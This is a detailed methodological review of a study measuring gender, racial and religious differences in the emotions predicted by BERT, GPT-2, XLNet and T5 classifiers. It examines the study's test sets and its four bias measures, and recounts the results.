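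Their results show that no website supplies more than 1% of C4's text, so a random sample of several million sentences is unlikely to depend on a few sites. For T5, the sample's coverage of C4 is a smaller concern than the word lists.

In one of their sixteen analyses, Elazar and colleagues measured the sentiment (how positive or negative the wording is) of sentences that contain demographic terms. Sentences with "black" were more negative in every collection they compared, and they found little other variation. The emotion shares show almost the reverse pattern, with large gaps for religion and very small ones for race.

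The two results can both be right. Sentiment runs from negative to positive, so it doesn't distinguish anger from fear or sadness. An average over all sentences with a term includes many neutral ones, which can hide a difference that appears only in emotional sentences. But the disagreement is a reason to doubt both main findings of the word counts. The religious gaps may depend on terms such as "taliban" and "christmas", and the lack of a racial gap may come from overlapping lists.

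Hugging Face also reported skewed word associations for religious groups in FineWeb, a large collection of web text it released in 2024. This makes it less likely that the religious imbalance is purely a product of Kadan and colleagues' lists, although the FineWeb finding covers associations with any kind of word, not specifically with fear or joy.

This would be fairly easy to check directly. The lists are public, so researchers could repeat the count without the armed groups, the holidays and the unrelated names, and report each remaining term separately. Elazar and colleagues' search tool can also retrieve documents that contain a given word. Researchers could read a few hundred C4 sentences that pair a Muslim term with a fear term and count how often Muslims are afraid, how often others fear them, and how often the sentence is about an armed group.

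## How is a difference in predicted emotion measured?

The gaps that Kadan and colleagues report between groups depend partly on the language models and partly on how they trained the classifiers, which sentence pairs they chose and how they compared the predictions.

### Training the classifiers

Fear is the most common label among the 8,566 training tweets, so a classifier may default to it when a sentence contains few clues. This could explain why classifiers predict fear for sentences with nothing frightening in them. In one example from the preprint by Kadan and colleagues, a classifier predicted fear for "Shelly ordered a salad on her first date to appear dainty" and joy for the same sentence about Jeffrey.

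The tweets come from a SemEval-2018 task in which competitors had to grade how strongly each tweet expressed a given emotion. Kadan and colleagues kept the emotion as the label and dropped the grade, so a mildly irritated tweet and a furious one were both labelled "anger". The labels therefore didn't record strength, which is another reason to read prediction intensity only as confidence.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) explain in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* that the organisers collected such tweets by searching Twitter for emotion words, and that people then labelled them. A classifier can get many of these tweets right just by learning which words go with which label. It trains on fewer sentences that express an emotion indirectly or not at all.

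Each model went through the training tweets 100 times. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, was 0.00001 for BERT and 0.000001 for the other three. BERT's parameters could move roughly ten times as far from their pretrained values, so fine-tuning could overwrite more of what BERT had learned in pretraining. If BERT was less biased than T5, for example, the higher learning rate could be the reason.

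Neither the main text of the journal article nor the preprint reports how many of the 1,464 validation tweets each classifier labelled correctly. Labelling every tweet "sadness" would be right 27% of the time, so a useful classifier should do much better. Without accuracy figures, it's hard to compare the models' biases. A poor classifier may change its prediction whenever any word changes, which would produce large gaps between groups even if it had learned nothing about those groups.

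### Three sets of sentence pairs

Kadan and colleagues took their test sentences from three existing collections:

| Test set | Origin | Example pair | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEC | Researchers' templates | "My daughter feels devastated" / "My son feels devastated" | 1,400 gender, 2,800 race |
| BITS | Researchers' templates | "My woman friend made me feel alarmed" / "My man friend made me feel alarmed" | 120 for each two gender groups, 72 race |
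| CSP | Crowd workers' sentences, edited | "Men know how to shoot" / "Women know how to shoot" | 263 gender, 566 race, 104 for each two religions |

Kiritchenko and Mohammad created the Equity Evaluation Corpus (EEC) from eleven templates, such as "[person] feels [emotion word]". Seven of the templates have a slot for an emotion word, and each takes 20 such words, for a total of 140 combinations. To test for gender differences, Kadan and colleagues used 1,400 sentence pairs, which combine each of the 140 with ten pairs of phrases, such as "my aunt" and "my uncle". For race, they used 2,800 sentence pairs, which combine each of the 140 with 20 pairs of first names. In one pair, the predicted probability of fear was 0.965 for "Roger feels fearful" and 0.865 for "Jerome feels fearful".

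The emotion word usually makes the right label obvious, although a few labels are debatable, such as fear for "discouraged" and sadness for "serious". But a clear emotion word can also make the same bias in the model look much smaller, because a group term changes the probability less when the prediction is already confident. Suppose a group term raises the raw score for joy by 0.5. A probability of 0.50 would rise to 0.62, but one of 0.98 would rise only to 0.99.

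Kadan and colleagues left out the 240 EEC sentences that contain no emotion word, such as "My sister has two children". These sentences might have been more revealing, since Kiritchenko and Mohammad found that gender terms tended to shift predictions more in them.

BITS, the Bias Identification Test in Sentiments, comes from Pranav Narayanan Venkit and Shomir Wilson's 2021 study of bias against people with disabilities. It's the only one of the three collections with sentences about non-binary people. Some of its wording is unnatural, and small changes in wording can affect the predictions. In the published examples of "My [group] friend made me feel alarmed", the fear probability was higher for "woman" (0.750) than for "man" (0.694), but lower for "girl" (0.616) than for "boy" (0.662). If these predictions come from the same classifier, which the preprint doesn't specify, switching from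 "woman" and "man" to "girl" and "boy" reversed the apparent gender bias. "Girl friend" and "boy friend" also suggest a romantic partner, unlike "non-binary friend".

### How Kadan and colleagues edited CrowS-Pairs

CSP is an edited subset of CrowS-Pairs, a collection of 1,508 sentence pairs about stereotypes that Nangia and colleagues published in 2020. The sentences in the original pairs often differ in more than the group they mention. One pair is "African American people are not very ambitious as a whole" and "European American people are very ambitious as a whole". A classifier should make different predictions for these two sentences, because only one contains "not".

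Kadan and colleagues checked the pairs by hand and made such sentences match. In this case they wrote two pairs, one in which both groups are ambitious and one in which neither is. They also dropped the pairs about age, nationality and other topics, and added versions for three religions. This left 1,970 sentences.

The edits remove the most obvious differences, but some of the published pairs still differ in more than the group:

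- "There he met a well spoken young man named Jake" became sad when the name was "Raven". A raven is also a bird with gloomy associations, and the BERT version in the study ignores capital letters, so it can't use them to tell the name from the bird.
- One pair compares an "American boy" with an "African boy", which changes his nationality or continent as well as suggesting a race.
- "Joe loved fried chicken because he's white" was classified as joy, and the version with "black" as sadness. Only the second sentence repeats a familiar racist stereotype.

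Kadan and colleagues expect an unbiased model to predict the same emotion, with the same intensity, for both sentences of a pair. This is reasonable for "My daughter feels devastated" and "My son feels devastated", but less so for the chicken example, where a fair reader might well find one sentence offensive and the other merely strange. A negative prediction for the offensive sentence could come from a link between Black people and sadness, or between racist remarks and negative emotions.

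### Four measures

The four measures are easiest to compare on the same invented predictions. All four pairs here name a man in one sentence and a woman in the other:

| Pair | Man | Woman | Man's intensity minus woman's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Joy, 0.80 | Joy, 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 2 | Joy, 0.60 | Joy, 0.75 | −0.15 |
| 3 | Joy, 0.90 | Joy, 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 4 | Joy, 0.55 | Fear, 0.50 | Different labels |

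The **demographic parity ratio** (DP) uses only the labels. It divides the rate at which one group gets a label by the higher rate of the other group:

DP = lower rate ÷ higher rate

All four sentences about men have the label joy, but only three of the four about women do, so DP for joy is 0.75 ÷ 1 = 0.75. A value of 1 means equal rates, and Kadan and colleagues treat any value below 0.80 as bias. For fear, the rates are 0 for men and 0.25 for women, so a single sentence is enough to make DP 0, the most extreme value possible.

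DP doesn't show which group has the higher rate. It can also miss changes that go in opposite directions. If the prediction for one pair changes from joy to fear when "he" becomes "she", and the prediction for another changes from fear to joy, the rates stay equal and DP is 1.

The **mean intensity difference** averages the gaps between the two intensities, ignoring their signs. With *a* for the first group's intensity, *b* for the second group's and *N* for the number of pairs:

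Mean intensity difference = sum of |*a* − *b*| ÷ *N*

For the three pairs in which both sentences have the label joy, this gives (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.30) ÷ 3 = 0.18. The result can't be negative, so it shows how much the predictions change but not which group scores higher. Random changes also raise it. Kiritchenko and Mohammad, whom Kadan and colleagues cite for this measure, kept the direction by averaging the pairs with higher scores for women separately from those with higher scores for men.

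The **paired t-test** keeps the signs and checks whether the average gap is larger than chance would explain:

*t* = average of (*a* − *b*) ÷ (standard deviation of the gaps ÷ √*N*)

The average gap is 0.083 and the standard deviation is 0.225, so *t* is 0.64. The p-value is about 0.59, so chance alone would produce an average gap at least this large about 59% of the time. Kadan and colleagues call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

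The **Average Confidence Score** (ACS), which they take from the CrowS-Pairs paper, is based on ratios:

ACS = sum of (1 − *a* ÷ *b*) ÷ *N*

The values for the three joy pairs are −0.14, 0.20 and −0.50, which average to −0.15. Kadan and colleagues interpret a negative ACS as higher intensity for the first group, here men, and a positive ACS as higher intensity for the second.

### Which pairs count towards each emotion

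Kadan and colleagues report all four measures separately for anger, fear, joy and sadness. In the EEC and BITS, each pair can be assigned to an emotion by its emotion word. Kadan and colleagues don't explain how they assigned the CSP sentences, which have no emotion labels. The three intensity measures need this assignment, but DP doesn't because it only counts predicted labels.

T5's published DP values for joy are 0.624 for Christian and Muslim sentences, 0.375 for Christian and Jewish ones, and 0.600 for Muslim and Jewish ones. These ratios would fit 8 Christian, 5 Muslim and 3 Jewish sentences labeled joy. The other emotions' ratios also fit whole numbers, and the resulting counts for each religion add up to 104, so the counts are very likely right.

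At least five of the eight Christian sentences labeled joy must therefore have a Jewish version with a different label. Yet the mean intensity difference for joy between these groups is only 0.001, which would be very surprising if it included those pairs. Kadan and colleagues probably compared intensities only when both sentences had the same label, which would leave at most three pairs here.

If the intensity measures include only pairs whose two sentences got the same label, they leave out the pairs in which the group term had the largest effect. The pair about men and women knowing how to drive would be left out of all of them, because its sentences got different labels. A classifier whose labels differed within more pairs could even get a smaller mean intensity difference, because fewer of its uncertain predictions would remain in the average.

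Some DP values are also based on few sentences. GPT-2 predicted anger for 15 Christian and 9 Muslim sentences out of 104, which gives a DP of 0.600. If it had predicted anger for three more Muslim sentences, the DP would have reached the threshold of 0.80.

### Why the Average Confidence Score favours one answer

A more basic problem with ACS is that it doesn't treat the two groups equally. If one pair has intensities of 0.5 and 0.8 and another has 0.8 and 0.5, the groups have the same average intensity, so the score should be 0. But the first pair contributes 1 − 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375, and the second contributes 1 − 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = −0.6. The average is −0.11, which Kadan and colleagues would read as higher intensity for the first group.

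This happens because a ratio above 1 lies further from 1 than its mirror image does. With *r* for the ratio in one pair and 1 ÷ *r* for the ratio in the other, the average is:

1 − (*r* + 1 ÷ *r*) ÷ 2 = −(*r* − 1)² ÷ 2*r*

A square can't be negative, so this result is below 0 unless *r* is 1. The error grows quickly as the gaps widen. If one intensity in each mirrored pair is 10% higher than the other, the average is about −0.005. At 20% it is −0.017, and at 50% it is −0.083.

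A single pair can also have a much larger negative effect than positive effect. The highest of four probabilities is always at least 0.25, so the ratio of two prediction intensities lies between 0.25 and 4. One pair can therefore contribute between −3 and 0.75.

Random variation thus pushes ACS in the negative direction, which indicates more of the emotion for whichever group comes first. Kadan and colleagues always put men before women and non-binary people, European Americans before African Americans, and Christians before Muslims and Jews. Because the error doesn't depend on the emotion, a classifier with no consistent preference would tend to get scores suggesting more joy, anger, fear and sadness for men, European Americans and Christians.

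Small negative scores are therefore weak evidence of a bias. Positive scores are more convincing because the built-in error lowers scores, although chance can still produce them. Averaging the logarithm of the ratio would remove the error, because the logarithms of 0.5 ÷ 0.8 and 0.8 ÷ 0.5 cancel out. So would using the plain average of *a* − *b*, as the t-test already does.

### Why a tiny gap can be significant

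The t-test avoids this problem, but its result depends heavily on the number of pairs. If the three invented joy pairs were each repeated 100 times, the average gap would still be 0.083, but the p-value would fall from 0.59 to less than one in a billion. On the EEC, GPT-2's predicted sadness intensity differs between men and women by only 0.011 on average, but the p-value is below 10⁻²⁸. A difference this small may be consistent, but it would rarely change a label.

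The test also assumes that the pairs are independent. In the EEC, each emotion has 35 combinations of template and emotion word, so its 700 race pairs reuse the same 20 pairs of names. If a classifier's predictions are unusual for one name, perhaps because it's rare, the effect can appear in 35 pairs, so the p-values are probably too small.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad partly avoided this by averaging the scores for all the names in a group before comparing the groups. This gave them 144 comparisons for race, while Kadan and colleagues had 2,800. Averaging also reduced the influence of any one name and removed the need to decide whether to compare Jerome with Roger or with Adam.

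They also corrected for running 438 tests by requiring a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 438, or about 0.0001. Kadan and colleagues report 176 p-values (four models × four emotions × eleven comparisons) and use a threshold of 0.05 for each. Even if no classifier treated any groups differently, about nine of the 176 would fall below that threshold by chance. Applying the same correction to their tests would require a p-value below about 0.0003.

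### Are sentence pairs a fair test?

A small change in a template's wording can also change the result. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded templates from earlier studies without changing their meaning, then measured bias again on four tasks. The changes in measured bias ranged from an 81% reduction to a 162% increase. Emotion classification may be less sensitive to wording when the sentence contains a word like "furious", but the EEC has only seven templates with emotion words, and its creators wrote all of them.

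Sentences from real text may reveal subtler associations than neutral templates do, but their other words can also affect the result. *Mind Your Bias* (Husse and Spitz, 2022) compared templates with Reddit comments in tests of how strongly language models associate groups with other words. On average, the templates gave larger effects, but the Reddit comments gave more significant results.

Husse and Spitz also found that names worked better than group terms for detecting racial bias, but a name can also suggest a person's age or religion. They recommend group terms for gender, where both worked about equally well. The EEC's race pairs use only names, while CSP mixes names with terms such as "black" and "African American", so the two can give different results for race even if both work as intended.

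Coding errors caused part of the disagreement between the earlier studies. For example, code that Tan and Celis had reused for the language model ELMo retrieved representations of characters instead of words. The results agreed better after Husse and Spitz corrected such errors. Husse and Spitz tested associations inside language models, not the predictions of emotion classifiers, so their findings show which choices to check but not how much these choices affected Kadan and colleagues' results.

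*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, a 2021 paper by Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues, is the best-known criticism of CrowS-Pairs. It examined CrowS-Pairs and three similar test sets, and found that such test sets often don't make clear what they measure and rest on unstated assumptions about what a stereotype is. Kadan and colleagues' edits fix some mismatched pairs but can't establish which emotion a stereotype should receive. Making the sentences match can also turn a stereotype into a statement that nobody would normally make.

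Sentence pairs are still useful. In ordinary tweets, predictions might differ between groups because people mention the groups when writing about different events. Both sentences in a pair describe the same event, so any difference in the prediction must come from the changed words. Seshadri and colleagues themselves call templates a convenient and helpful way to diagnose a model's weaknesses. Kadan and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the test sentences and measures, and plan to add more real-world sentences with known emotions.

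It is hard to tell whether the group or the particular word caused a difference. One could check by swapping words within the same group, such as "Roger" for "Adam" or "my aunt" for "my mother". If these swaps changed the predictions as much as swaps between groups, the gaps between groups would be weak evidence of an effect of race or gender. Kadan and colleagues don't report this comparison, but the EEC already contains the sentences needed for it.

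## Which groups did the four models treat differently?

All four classifiers predicted fear for more sentences about Muslims than for the same sentences about Christians. They also tended to predict fear and joy with more confidence for European Americans than for African Americans. The differences between men and women were mostly small, though some were very consistent.

Kadan and colleagues published one table of results for each model. Each covers four emotions and eleven comparisons between groups: five for gender, three for race and three for religion. This gives 176 results for each measure. A recount of the results that pass each threshold gives:

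| Comparison | Results | p below 0.05 | p below 0.0003 | DP below 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 80 | 36 | 7 | 2 |
| Race | 48 | 24 | 9 | 3 |
| Religion | 48 | 17 | 4 | 21 |
| All | 176 | 77 | 20 | 26 |

The 77 p-values below 0.05 are far more than the nine or so expected by chance, and 20 remain significant at the corrected threshold of 0.0003.

Where the bias appears depends on the measure. Intensities differ significantly in half of the results for race but in only about a third of those for religion. Labels differ mainly for religion, which has 21 of the 26 DP values below 0.80.

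All 26 come from CSP, the set of edited sentences written by crowd workers. On the two template sets, EEC and BITS, the lowest DP is 0.866. Kadan and colleagues tested religion only on CSP, so a comparison across all the test sets makes religion look worse than gender and race. On CSP alone, the mean intensity difference is still largest for religion, but only slightly, averaging 0.087 compared with 0.081 for race and 0.067 for gender.

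### Why intensities differ more often than labels

A label changes only if another emotion becomes more probable than the one that ranked highest. In one of the study's examples, "It is always the Christian people who think their films are the best", the probability of joy was 0.996, compared with 0.488 for the version about Muslims, but both were labelled joy. Kadan and colleagues likewise explain the pattern in their tables by saying that most differences in intensity are too small to change the label.

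The two thresholds also differ in strictness. DP falls below 0.80 only if one group gets a label more than a fifth less often than the other, while even a tiny gap can be statistically significant. For example, T5's joy intensities on BITS differ between men and women by an average of 0.0002, which is too small for a user to notice but has a p-value of 0.025.

In 19 of the EEC's 21 significant results, the mean intensity difference is below 0.05. A gap that small could matter if a company acted only on predictions above a fixed cutoff, but only for sentences close to that cutoff. The doctor pair's gap of 0.194 between "he" and "she" is not typical, since it is larger than any of the 176 averages.

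A large average gap isn't always a bias either. This table gives all four measures for some of the most notable results, all of them on CSP:

| Model and emotion | Groups | DP | Mean intensity difference | p-value | ACS | Higher intensity for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, anger | European / African American | 0.903 | 0.106 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.070 | African American |
| T5, sadness | European / African American | 0.972 | 0.103 | 0.957 | −0.030 | Neither |
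| BERT, fear | European / African American | 0.743 | 0.109 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | −0.123 | European American |
| BERT, sadness | European / African American | 0.724 | 0.116 | 10⁻¹² | 0.100 | African American |
| GPT-2, fear | Christian / Muslim | 0.883 | 0.139 | 6.9 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.159 | Muslim |
| BERT, joy | Christian / Muslim | 0.455 | 0.148 | 0.033 | −0.240 | Christian |
| BERT, joy | Christian / Jewish | 0.637 | 0.031 | 0.425 | −0.022 | Neither |
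| BERT, joy | Muslim / Jewish | 0.713 | 0.130 | 0.021 | 0.169 | Jewish |

The last column follows the sign of the ACS where the p-value is below 0.05, because the published t-tests don't show a direction.

T5's mean intensity difference is almost the same for anger and sadness. For anger, the intensity is usually higher for African Americans. For sadness, changing the group in a sentence moves T5's prediction by about 0.10 on average, but the prediction is as likely to rise as to fall, so the differences cancel out and the p-value is 0.957. This is a sign of an unstable classifier, and it doesn't put either group at a consistent disadvantage.

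### Religion

Many of the low DP values for religion come from only a few sentences. BERT's values for joy, for example, are 0.455, 0.637 and 0.713, which fit counts of 11 Christian, 7 Jewish and 5 Muslim sentences (5 ÷ 11 = 0.455, 7 ÷ 11 = 0.636 and 5 ÷ 7 = 0.714).

The method that gave T5's joy counts also works for the other labels and models. The following counts add up to 104 for each religion and reproduce every published DP value for religion to within 0.002:

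| Model | Label | Christian | Muslim | Jewish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Anger | 24 | 26 | 26 |
| | Fear | 54 | 63 | 61 |
| | Joy | 11 | 5 | 7 |
| | Sadness | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-2 | Anger | 15 | 9 | 13 |
| | Fear | 68 | 77 | 67 |
| | Joy | 6 | 11 | 10 |
| | Sadness | 15 | 7 | 14 |
| XLNet | Anger | 33 | 40 | 38 |
| | Fear | 34 | 42 | 34 |
| | Joy | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| | Sadness | 30 | 16 | 25 |
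| T5 | Anger | 31 | 30 | 38 |
| | Fear | 47 | 60 | 43 |
| | Joy | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| | Sadness | 18 | 9 | 20 |

These inferred counts are more informative than the ratios because they show which group got each label more often. Every model predicted fear for more Muslim than Christian sentences, with a surplus of 9 each for BERT and GPT-2, 8 for XLNet and 13 for T5. Every model also predicted sadness for fewer Muslim than Christian sentences. Only BERT showed a similar surplus of fear for Jewish sentences.

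The DP threshold mostly fails to flag this pattern. For fear, the DP between Christians and Muslims is 0.857 in BERT, 0.883 in GPT-2, 0.810 in XLNet and 0.783 in T5, so only T5 counts as biased. For BERT's joy labels, a smaller difference of six sentences gives a DP of 0.455. The ratio depends heavily on how common the label is, and no model predicted joy for more than 11 of the 104 sentences about any religion.

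For 14 of the 21 low DP values for religion, neither group has more than 15 sentences with the label in question. With so few sentences, a single label can change the ratio substantially. XLNet labels 7 Christian and 6 Muslim sentences as joy, which gives a DP of about 0.86. If one of the six had received another label, DP would have been 0.71, low enough to count as a religious bias in joy by the study's standard.

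The imbalance in joy predictions also differs in direction between the models. BERT predicted joy for more Christian than Muslim sentences (11 and 5), and GPT-2 did the reverse (6 and 11). A reader who saw a low DP for joy in both models could easily think they had the same bias.

The agreement on fear is the more interesting result, but the four classifiers' results aren't independent, because Kadan and colleagues fine-tuned them on the same tweets and tested them on the same sentences. If the wording of ten or so sentences happens to fit badly with "Muslim", it could affect the predictions of all four.

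The intensities add strong evidence that GPT-2 treats sentences about Muslims differently. It predicts more intense fear for sentences about Muslims than for those about Christians (mean difference 0.139) or Jews (0.158), with both p-values below 10⁻¹². The difference between Christians and Jews is 0.069 and isn't significant.

This result is also based on more sentences than BERT's joy result for the same two groups. From the counts above, between 41 and 68 Christian–Muslim pairs must have the label fear on both sides, while BERT's joy result can include at most five pairs with the label joy on both sides. If Kadan and colleagues compared intensities only within pairs that had the same label, as seems likely, BERT's mean difference of 0.148 for joy is an average of at most five numbers.

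The evidence for a link between Muslims and fear is less clear in the other models. BERT's fear intensity is higher for Muslims than for Christians, but the p-value is 0.044. XLNet shows no significant difference in fear between any two religions. T5 labeled 13 more Muslim than Christian sentences as fear, but its confidence in that label was about the same for both groups and lower for Jews.

BERT and XLNet both predict more intense anger for Muslims than for Christians or Jews, while T5 predicts more intense anger for Jews than for Muslims. Of the 17 significant intensity results for religion, 15 involve Muslims. Two thirds of the religion comparisons include Muslims, so we would expect 11 or 12 even if no religion stood out.

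### Race

Fear also shows the most consistent racial difference. Eight of the twelve results (four models on three test sets) are significant, and in all eight the intensity is higher for European Americans. ACS has a built-in error that favours the first group, here European Americans, but the t-test doesn't have this error.

BERT has the largest of these differences. On CSP, its mean intensity difference for fear is 0.109, and its labels differ too, with a DP of 0.743. T5 has a similar intensity difference (0.099), but its labels differ less (DP 0.867).

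The difference for joy is in the same direction, with all four models predicting significantly higher joy intensity for European Americans on CSP. In one of Kadan and colleagues' examples, the probability of joy for a sentence about a real athletic play was 0.951 with the name "Carl" and 0.747 with "Jamal".

European Americans get higher intensities for both a pleasant and an unpleasant emotion, possibly because the classifiers are more confident about familiar names. On the EEC, where the race pairs differ only in first names, 14 of the 16 ACS values are negative, which suggests higher intensity for European Americans regardless of the emotion. A classifier trained on text where "Roger" appeared more often than "Jerome" might be more confident in its label for "Roger feels fearful" without linking white people to fear. However, many of the EEC values are close to zero, and CSP has some large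 differences in the other direction that familiarity can't explain.

Anger is the clearest case. T5's anger intensity on CSP is higher for African Americans, with a mean difference of 0.106. GPT-2 has a significant difference in the same direction on all three test sets, but its largest mean difference is only 0.050. XLNet's only significant result for anger is in the opposite direction, and BERT has none. BERT's DP for anger on CSP is 1.000, which means it predicted anger equally often for both groups.

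On CSP, BERT predicts higher sadness intensity for African Americans, and the difference is large (DP = 0.724). XLNet has a smaller difference in the same direction. T5's two significant results for sadness, on the EEC and BITS, show higher intensity for European Americans.

T5's anger predictions on the EEC are another case of instability with little bias. The mean intensity difference is 0.101, the largest on that test set, but the ACS is only 0.005. The prediction changes a lot from one name to another, but almost as often in favour of one group as the other. The p-value is 0.001, so there is probably also a small difference between the groups, but most of the 0.101 comes from individual names.

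### Gender

On the EEC, all four models predicted higher sadness intensity for men than for women. The difference was significant in each model, with p-values from 0.013 for XLNet to below 10⁻²⁸ for GPT-2. BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet predicted higher anger intensity for women. T5 predicted higher anger intensity for men, with a mean difference of 0.039, the largest gender difference on the EEC.

GPT-2's gap for sadness is tiny but very consistent. Its mean intensity difference (0.011) and its ACS (−0.012) are so close in size that the intensity was almost certainly higher for men in nearly every pair.

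The only gender differences in labels that cross the DP threshold are T5's on CSP, with 0.765 for anger and 0.778 for fear. T5's intensities for the same sentences don't differ significantly, so a model can label two groups differently without being consistently more confident for one of them. DP doesn't show which gender received a label more often, but one published pair suggests how both ratios could be low. "Men know how to shoot" was labeled anger, and "Women know how to shoot" was labeled fear. Several pairs like this would raise anger for men and fear for women.

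In other published examples, the predicted emotion was joy when Tom repaired a tractor but sadness when Susan did, and joy when Jack took part in a bull riding event but fear when Sharon did. Many of these pairs show a woman doing something traditionally associated with men. The models may respond to this unusual combination, which is absent from sentences like "My aunt feels furious". Kadan and colleagues chose the examples to illustrate bias, so the examples don't show how often such changes occur.

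The results for non-binary people differ in direction between models. T5's fear intensity is higher for non-binary people than for men, with a mean difference of 0.079 (p = 0.003), while BERT's is higher for men, with a mean difference of 0.085 (p = 0.043). GPT-2 and XLNet show no significant difference in fear. For anger, BERT's intensity is higher for non-binary people than for men, while the other three models' intensities are higher for men. These results come from BITS, which has 120 short template sentences per group, and most of the differences are below 0.04.

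### Is T5 the most biased model?

Kadan and colleagues rank T5 as the most biased model, followed by BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet. They base this on the number of DP values below 0.80, the five largest mean intensity differences and the number of significant p-values. The order depends on which measure and threshold one uses:

| Measure | BERT | GPT-2 | XLNet | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP below 0.75 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
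| DP below 0.80 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| DP below 0.85 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| p below 0.05 | 22 | 16 | 18 | 21 |
| p below 0.0003 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Average of the 44 mean intensity differences | 0.054 | 0.039 | 0.045 | 0.059 |

The published ranking matches the DP counts at a threshold of 0.80. At 0.75, T5 has fewer low values than BERT, because four of T5's ten lie between 0.75 and 0.80. At 0.85, GPT-2 has fewer than XLNet, because several of XLNet's values lie just above 0.80.

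Kadan and colleagues also conclude that only BERT has a racial bias in its labels. For joy, BERT's DP between the two racial groups is 0.797, which counts as bias, while XLNet's is 0.804, which doesn't, although the values are practically the same. BERT's lower values for fear and sadness support the conclusion better.

The p-values don't fully support the ranking either. At the looser threshold, BERT has one more significant result than T5, and GPT-2 has two fewer than XLNet. XLNet has the fewest only at the stricter threshold, where it has two and each of the others has six.

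Kadan and colleagues point out that three of the five largest mean intensity differences come from T5 and none from XLNet. All five concern religion, which has the fewest CSP sentences. The largest, T5's difference of 0.183 for joy between Christians and Muslims, isn't significant and probably rests on five pairs at most. The average over all 44 results is less sensitive to such extremes, and T5 still has the highest average, but GPT-2 has the lowest.

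T5 and BERT show larger differences than GPT-2 and XLNet on most measures, but the order within each pair isn't reliable. Even the contrast between the pairs may have little to do with pretraining, because BERT had a higher learning rate and a less accurate classifier could also produce larger differences.

### Do the predictions reflect stereotypes?

Kadan and colleagues interpret several of the patterns as social stereotypes. They connect anger for African Americans with the "Angry Black" stereotype, fear for European Americans with white people's fear of crime and racial prejudice, and fear for non-binary people with homophobia. They suggest fear for Muslims is probably due to Islamophobia in the text, and cite earlier research in which GPT-3 associated Muslims with violence. Kadan's thesis reports the same result for Muslims and cites similar evidence, but doesn't name Islamophobia as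 the cause.

The experiments didn't test these explanations, so they remain interpretations. The explanations for fear are especially flexible because the classifier doesn't identify who is afraid. For European Americans, the stereotype is that they feel fear, and for Muslims, that others fear them, so a higher fear intensity for any group could fit one kind of explanation or the other. If fear had been higher for African Americans, a stereotype of Black people as dangerous would have explained that too.

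The evidence also varies between models. Kadan and colleagues illustrate the stereotypes with plots from the model with the largest mean intensity difference for each pattern: T5 for anger, BERT for fear among European Americans, and GPT-2 for fear among Muslims. BERT shows no significant racial difference in anger, and it assigns lower fear intensity to non-binary people than to men, the opposite of what the homophobia explanation predicts.

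Gender is a fairer test, because Kadan and colleagues describe the stereotype in their introduction, before they present any results. People tend to associate women with fear and sadness, and men with anger and pride. On the EEC, BERT and XLNet have a significantly higher fear intensity for women, though GPT-2 has a slightly higher one for men. But sadness is higher for men in all four models and anger is higher for women in three, the opposite of what we would expect if the models had simply absorbed this stereotype.

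## Do other emotion classifiers and newer models show the same differences?

Other emotion systems also predict different emotions for different social groups, but not always in the same direction as BERT, GPT-2, XLNet and T5. The most consistent result is that they predict more anger for African Americans. Gender differences vary far more, and seem to depend on whether a model is given text about a man or woman, or is prompted to answer as one.

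Kadan and colleagues tested sentences about a group, such as "Women know how to drive". Other researchers used texts written by members of a group, which may not mention the group. Others told a model to answer as a member of the group. The same model can do well on one test and badly on another. A classifier could give "The Black man missed his train" and "The white man missed his train" the same label, yet mistake a friendly tweet by a Black author for an angry one because of its slang. A chatbot that answers "anger" in the role of a Black man might still label texts about Black men fairly.

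None of these researchers counted emotions in pretraining text, so their results can show how common the differences are, but not whether the text caused them.

### Sentences about a group

The largest comparison is slightly older than BERT. Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested 219 systems that 50 teams had entered in SemEval-2018, the competition that also supplied the tweets Kadan and colleagues used for fine-tuning. Each system predicted either the strength of one emotion or how positive the writer felt, on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlike with prediction intensity, a higher score here does mean a stronger emotion. The teams also had to run their systems on the EEC sentences, but the organisers did not explain why until after the competition, so the teams could not tune their systems to pass the test.

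This table gives the number of systems with significantly higher scores for each group. The systems not counted showed no significant difference. There were 45 systems in total for joy and 46 for each of the other emotions.

| Emotion | Women | Men | African American names | European American names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 21 | 13 | 28 | 7 |
| Fear | 12 | 23 | 29 | 12 |
| Joy | 25 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
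| Sadness | 18 | 16 | 35 | 5 |

About three quarters of the systems had a significant gender difference, and more had a racial one. Most differences were small. In systems with a significant difference, the average was at most 0.03, although the scores for one pair of sentences differed by 0.34. The racial differences were mostly around 0.01, partly because they were calculated from averages over 20 names.

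Most of the systems without a significant gender difference had done poorly on the tweets. Their scores changed by about 0.04 when the gender changed, roughly twice as much as in the other systems, but in no consistent direction. A test that detects only consistent gaps can therefore make an erratic system look fair.

The 2018 results for joy match those for BERT, GPT-2, XLNet and T5, which also predicted more joy for European American names. But most of the 2018 systems predicted more fear for African American names, whereas the four newer classifiers predicted more fear for European American names wherever the racial difference was significant. Greater confidence about familiar names may explain the newer result, since it raises prediction intensity but not necessarily the estimated strength of an emotion.

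Kiritchenko and Mohammad also tested a simple baseline system that learned only from single words in the labelled tweets. It predicted slightly higher scores for European American names on all four emotions, whereas most systems predicted higher anger, fear and sadness for African American names. The baseline's racial gaps varied by less than 0.002, probably because such names are rare in the tweets. Many teams had added other resources, including emotion word lists and models pretrained on other text. These resources are a more likely source of the higher anger scores for African American names than the tweets are, although the learning method can also amplify or reverse a bias in the data.

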